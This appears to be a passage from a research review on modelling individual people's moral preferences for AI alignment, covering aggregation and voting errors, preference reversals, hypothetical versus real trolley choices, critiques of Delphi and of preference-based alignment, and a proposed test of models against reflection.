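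Averaging over many people mostly cancels errors that are independent and equally likely in either direction. If the estimate of each person's weight for youth is typically off by 2, the average over 1.3 million people is typically off by less than 0.002. Small groups benefit much less. Suppose 14 of 23 people favor option A, and each person's model casts the wrong vote 20% of the time. The majority vote is then for A only about 79% of the time.

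Errors that lean in one direction do not cancel out, however large the group. If 60% of people favor A, but the models are wrong about a quarter of them and right about everyone else, A gets 45% of the votes and loses. This could happen if a confusing picture or a badly chosen feature affected many people in the same way.

Averaging people's weights can also give a different result from letting their models vote, because people who answer more consistently get larger weights. Suppose one person chooses A 99% of the time and three others choose B 75% of the time. In the model that Noothigattu and colleagues use, the first person's preference counts as 2.33 and each of the others' as 0.67, so A wins by 2.33 to 2.01 even though three of the four people usually choose B.

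Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. With two options, the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. Averaging is therefore a good shortcut for the vote, but both methods used the same learned models, so their agreement doesn't show that either matches what the visitors would have chosen.

Lee and colleagues combine the individual models' rankings by vote. Each model ranks all the organizations that could receive a donation, and under the Borda rule an organization earns a point for every organization ranked below it. Participants thought some groups should have more say than others, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to the non-profit's staff. Only three staff members took part, so each of their models had about 15% of the total vote, and an error in one of those models could easily change the result.

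*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that adding voters makes Borda scores more accurate, even if each person answers only a few questions. But the Borda winner can still be much worse than the best option in a very large election. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) derives the worst case for a noisy-choice model, in which a higher β means that people choose what they prefer more consistently. When β is large, the best option can provide about β times as much total value as the Borda winner. People then nearly always choose what they prefer, even if the preference is mild, so their votes carry little information about its strength, and many mild preferences can defeat a few strong ones.

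*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises a more basic objection to the voting proposal, which is that it uses survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. Because there are no agreed ethical principles, Noothigattu and colleagues treat society's combined opinion as the best available substitute. Even if they are right, canceling errors can only improve the estimate of that opinion.

### Whether people want AI to profile their morals

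Personalization also depends on people's willingness to let a system model their morals. Zoe Purcell and Jean-François Bonnefon of the University of Toulouse studied a related use of AI, in which a system observes people's behavior and gives them moral scores that others can see. In *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, they report that about 40% of 446 British participants found it unacceptable for AI to measure moral traits, and 26% found it acceptable. Participants who expected the scores to be accurate were more likely to accept them.

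The researchers then asked whether people think their own morals are unusual. They sorted 495 Americans into 16 moral profiles by whether they scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Participants saw a chart of how common each profile was, with the bars unlabeled, and guessed which bar was theirs. Most (88%) underestimated how common their profile was. Another group also tended to underestimate it, even though they could earn money for accuracy.

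Some of this would happen even if people guessed at random, because a random guess is equally likely to land on any bar, but more people belong to the tall ones. Sixteen profiles also describe people's morals only crudely, so someone with a common profile could still be unusual in ways that matter for a particular dilemma.

In a final study of 506 people, participants tended to believe that AI would make more mistakes about unusual profiles. The more strongly they believed this, the worse they expected it to do on their own profiles. Purcell and Bonnefon conclude that people may keep resisting moral scoring even if it becomes more accurate. The participants' belief is reasonable if a system relies on group data, since it will be wrong most often about people who differ from the majority.

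The participants judged moral scoring in the abstract. Setionago (2023) notes in *People believe their moral traits are too distinct for AI to judge* that the studies didn't cover specific uses such as job applications or dating. They also didn't cover a private assistant that learns someone's values to serve them. People might accept such an assistant more readily than a public score, particularly if they could inspect and correct what it had learned.

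## Whether predicting answers amounts to modelling values

Suppose Anna always gives the kidney to whichever patient has waited longer, and a model predicts nearly all of her choices. The model may have learned her rule, or it may rely on age because older patients in its data had usually waited longer. Even if the model uses waiting time, we don't know why Anna does. She may think queues are fair, or she may just look at the first number on the page.

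Someone who calls this a good model of Anna could therefore be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model predicts Anna's answers | High accuracy on held-out answers, compared with the majority answer and the individual ceiling |
| It reaches answers the way she does | Correct predictions about more than her answers, such as which choices take her longest, and about cases where rival explanations disagree |
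| It represents what she values | Signs that she stands by the answers: they stay the same when the question changes form, match what she does, and survive reflection |

Most researchers have tested only whether models predict people's answers. Keswani and colleagues argue that whether an AI system decides the way people do can matter even more, because people expect it to justify its moral decisions. Accuracy alone can't show whether a model decides the way a person does, since models that predicted participant P4's kidney allocation choices about equally well represented P4's reasoning differently. Asking people for their reasons helps only partly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that people have limited insight into what causes their judgments and can explain choices they never made.

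### Answers that depend on the question

If Anna's answers express her values, two equivalent ways of asking a question should give the same result. In six studies with 719 participants, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (*Moral preference reversals*, 2024) found three ways to reverse people's moral judgments. They compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few.

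Their earlier poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), gives figures for a partly different set of five experiments. Higher ratings mean more right. Participants who saw only one kind of case gave an average of 0.13 to direct killing to save 100 people and 1.32 to indirect killing to save five. Participants who saw the cases side by side gave 0.59 and 0.50. The order reversed, but the second pair of ratings is almost equal, so seeing the cases together mainly removed the gap.

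A matching task, in which participants filled in the number of lives that would make the two acts equally right, had a larger effect. Someone who answers that the direct killing would have to save 20 people implies that it is the better act if it saves 100. In one experiment, 134 students did the matching task in one session and chose between the acts or rated them in another, about two weeks apart. Their matching answers favored direct killing to save 100 people in 86% of pairs, but their choices and ratings did so in only 53%. Predicting the choices and ratings from the matching answers would therefore give the wrong result at least a third of the time.

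The matching task may distort people's views. A participant who thinks no number of lives could justify the direct killing still has to write a number. But Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found a similar pattern in three studies with 500 people. Participants gave more priority to a treatment's effectiveness over quality of life when matching than when choosing or rating. A system that predicts patients' wishes could therefore reach different conclusions depending on how its designers asked about those wishes.

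Answers can also change when people consider the switch and footbridge cases together. Barak Corren and colleagues (2016) found that people who did so tended to either accept the sacrifice in both or reject it in both. The joint answers might be more considered, because people can see what distinction they are drawing, or people might just want to appear consistent.

Most studies of framing effects show each version of a question to a different group, which reveals little about individuals. If 60% of one group approves and 50% of the other does, anywhere from 10% to 90% of people might change their answer if they saw both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore tested the same people for four types of framing effect. They conclude that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments, which is compatible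 with others being reliable.

A model that takes the form of the question as an input could predict Anna's answers both when she is matching and when she is choosing. But it would then produce two conflicting rankings of the same acts, and its predictions would not show which one she would stand by.

Landy and colleagues suggest that people construct at least some moral judgments on the spot. If so, Anna may have no settled preference in these cases for a model to discover, but she could still have settled values. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) distinguishes unstable preferences between particular actions from the values that inform them, such as putting equality before efficiency.

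### Imagined and real choices

What people say about a dilemma may also differ from what they would do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, had students rate ten hypothetical dilemmas, then brought them into a laboratory one to two weeks later. Each student saw five mice in one cage and one mouse in another. After 20 seconds, the five mice would get a painful shock unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The shocks were fake, but the students didn't know that.

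Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% did not press the button. Among 83 others who only imagined the situation, 34% said they wouldn't press it. Students who were more willing to accept sacrifices in the ten dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button. But these ratings did not significantly predict what students did in the laboratory, although they did predict how quickly students pressed the button, how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

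Because 84% of students pressed the button, predicting that every student would press it was right 84% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

The study drew four published commentaries, which Bostyn and Roets (2019) answered together. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant link in one group and a nonsignificant link in another don't show that the two links differ. Their direct test found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets accepted that the study was too small for this test, but still considered the study good evidence that hypothetical answers do little to predict real behavior.

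Plunkett and Greene scored the hypothetical ratings differently and found a borderline link with the real choice. They also argued that trolley dilemmas are meant to reveal processes within people, not differences between them. This argument supports using the dilemmas to test theories, but not to predict what a particular person will do. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argued that hypothetical answers are worth studying even if they don't predict behavior, since people who never face such a choice still judge those who do. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, noted that earlier studies had compared real and imagined versions.

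The experiment also didn't ask students whether pressing the button was right. Someone could sincerely believe it was right and still be unable to press it. A mismatch between answers and behavior therefore doesn't show which better reflects the person's values.

In a later study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, each of 794 participants could let two human volunteers receive a real, painful shock or have a third receive it instead. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted these choices, according to the abstract. Bostyn, one of the researchers, calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

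Participants faced the choice twice, and about a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more fairly. Someone who wants to share out harm has good reason to choose differently once one side has been shocked. A model that treats the two occasions as the same question would classify these people as inconsistent. To represent the value behind their switch, a model would need the outcome of the first choice as an input.

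### Predicting what people call wrong

Even perfect prediction of people's moral judgments would not show that those judgments are correct. Talat and colleagues raise this objection to Delphi, the system trained on crowdworkers' moral labels, in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). Delphi's developers call it a model of descriptive ethics, or what people think is right. Talat and colleagues respond that it is an inconsistent model of normative ethics, or what people ought to do. They also criticize Delphi's training data and object to treating ethics as a test that a system can pass.

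Jiang and colleagues defend their aim as descriptive. They acknowledge that Delphi has biases and makes inconsistent judgments, but argue that an imperfect model can still be useful as a component of other AI systems.

Their defense works for the accuracy score, but less well for how Delphi presents its answers. Delphi outputs "it's wrong" rather than "most crowdworkers would call this wrong," which would leave open whether the crowdworkers are right. If most people in a society approve of an unjust practice, a model that perfectly predicts their verdicts will label it acceptable. Changing the wording would make Delphi's answers more accurate, but a designer would still need a reason to base a system's behavior on those verdicts.

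### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even an accurate model of someone's preferences is not a model of their values. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reasons, and without them a system is unlikely to extend the ranking to new cases in ways the person would endorse. For example, if Anna gives priority to the patient who has waited longer, a system can't predict her view of a patient who waited in comfort without information about whether she cares about fairness or about suffering.

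They next argue that people can't always rank their options. For example, someone choosing between a democratic country where they would risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not consider them equally good. If the options were exactly equal, a small bonus for moving to the secure country should lead the person to choose it, but many people would remain just as torn. A model that gives each option a single number can't represent this, because one number must be higher than the other or equal to it.

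Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling decisions in three stages. In a kidney case, Anna would first judge the options by each of her values separately, such as fairness and health benefits. She would then weigh these judgments against each other as far as she can, and finally choose. The model would keep her values separate and could leave some options unranked.

They also want a general-purpose AI assistant to follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on, instead of trying to satisfy its user's preferences. This would give the assistant a reason to refuse some requests even if it predicted perfectly what the user wanted.

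This is a strong argument against treating a table of choice probabilities as a complete account of what someone values. But a richer model is harder to test, because two accounts of Anna's reasons can imply the same choices, and her own explanations may be wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that simple numerical scores are useful because they are compact, and that any alternative should keep this advantage. Designers who want to base an assistant on agreed standards would still need evidence of what people would agree to, which includes people's moral judgments.

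### Why prediction still matters

If a model predicts Anna's answers no better than the majority answer does, we have little reason to believe it has captured her values in particular. Its designer could say that her answers are mistaken, but would need other evidence for that, because the same excuse could be made for any model, however bad.

Still, the most accurate model doesn't always best represent a person's values. Suppose Anna slightly prefers patient B to patient A, by 0.5 in the noisy-choice equation, but unknowingly adds 1.0 for whichever patient is listed first. She chooses A 62% of the time when A is first, and B 82% of the time when B is first. If each order is equally common, a model that copies this bias by always predicting the first patient is right 72% of the time. A model that always predicts B is right only 60% of the time, but it better reflects what Anna wants. Keswani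 and colleagues similarly argue that models should capture how people deliberate but ignore noise in how they apply their rules.

A model could therefore match Anna's considered judgment better than her quick answers do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise favor methods that give more weight to decisions people made after longer deliberation. But designers can't assume that Anna was mistaken whenever their model fails to predict her answer.

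### Testing a model against reflection

Researchers could test whether a model captures people's considered judgment by asking them for quick answers, recording the model's predictions, and asking again after they have reflected. If it does, their answers should match the predictions more often the second time.

To test whether reflection brings people closer to a model's predictions, researchers should compare the overall rate of agreement before and after reflection, using answers that the model didn't learn from. It isn't enough to show that people who disagreed with the model later switched to its prediction, because some would do so without reflecting. If Anna gives her usual answer 86% of the time and the model always predicts that answer, they will disagree 14% of the time. After a disagreement, her next answer will still match the prediction 86% of the time, even if she hasn't reflected.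 Her overall rate of agreement would stay at 86% unless reflection changed something.

The test would also need a group that answers twice without being asked to reflect, since repetition alone might change people's answers. Comparing each person's answers with models of other participants would show whether reflection brings people closer to their own model or just to the majority view. Researchers should fix the delay in advance. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as a person's continued support for an outcome when judged by their later preferences, so the result can depend on when they make that judgment.

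Participants must not see a model's prediction before they answer again, because some might move towards it even if it was based on no information about them. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, told people that an AI system had assessed what they cared about in kidney allocation, although the assessments were random. In one study, people whom the "AI" had described as caring more about life expectancy than dependents favored life expectancy in 56% of choices, compared with 45% in a control group. This difference was borderline significant, and other AI assessments had little or no clear effect. But when the same description supposedly came from expert psychologists, it raised the share from 40% to 60%.

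Reflecting with a chatbot could cause a similar problem. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice on sacrificing one person to save five influenced people's judgments even when it came without an argument. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot designed to change people's moral judgments of certain acts also slightly changed how severely they would punish those acts. The overall change in punishment ratings had disappeared two weeks later, so a delayed second test could help identify some temporary influence.

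In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tried part of this approach with 30 participants. Their system used GPT-3.5 to discuss examples with each person, suggest which features seemed to matter to them, and propose others they might consider. The model then predicted from the conversation how that person would judge new examples.

Nine participants judged self-driving car dilemmas. The model predicted 65% of their answers correctly, compared with 53% for a version that collected feedback without the reflective dialogue. The other 21 judged whether a simulated agent picking apples was behaving respectfully. For them, the model scored 68% and the version without the dialogue scored 59%. These scores average the accuracy for each of the two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

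These results suggest that reflective dialogue can help a model predict people's judgments, but the dialogue also gave the model more information about each person, which could explain the improvement even if reflection changed nobody's mind. In the car study, small neural networks that used no dialogue did better, reaching 79% after training on 30 of a participant's answers.

Participants judged the test examples only after the dialogue, so the study can't show whether they had moved towards the model's predictions. In interviews, several said their idea of respect had changed during the study, in some cases because of features the system had suggested. A follow-up could collect judgments before the dialogue as well, and have some participants reflect without any suggestions from the system.
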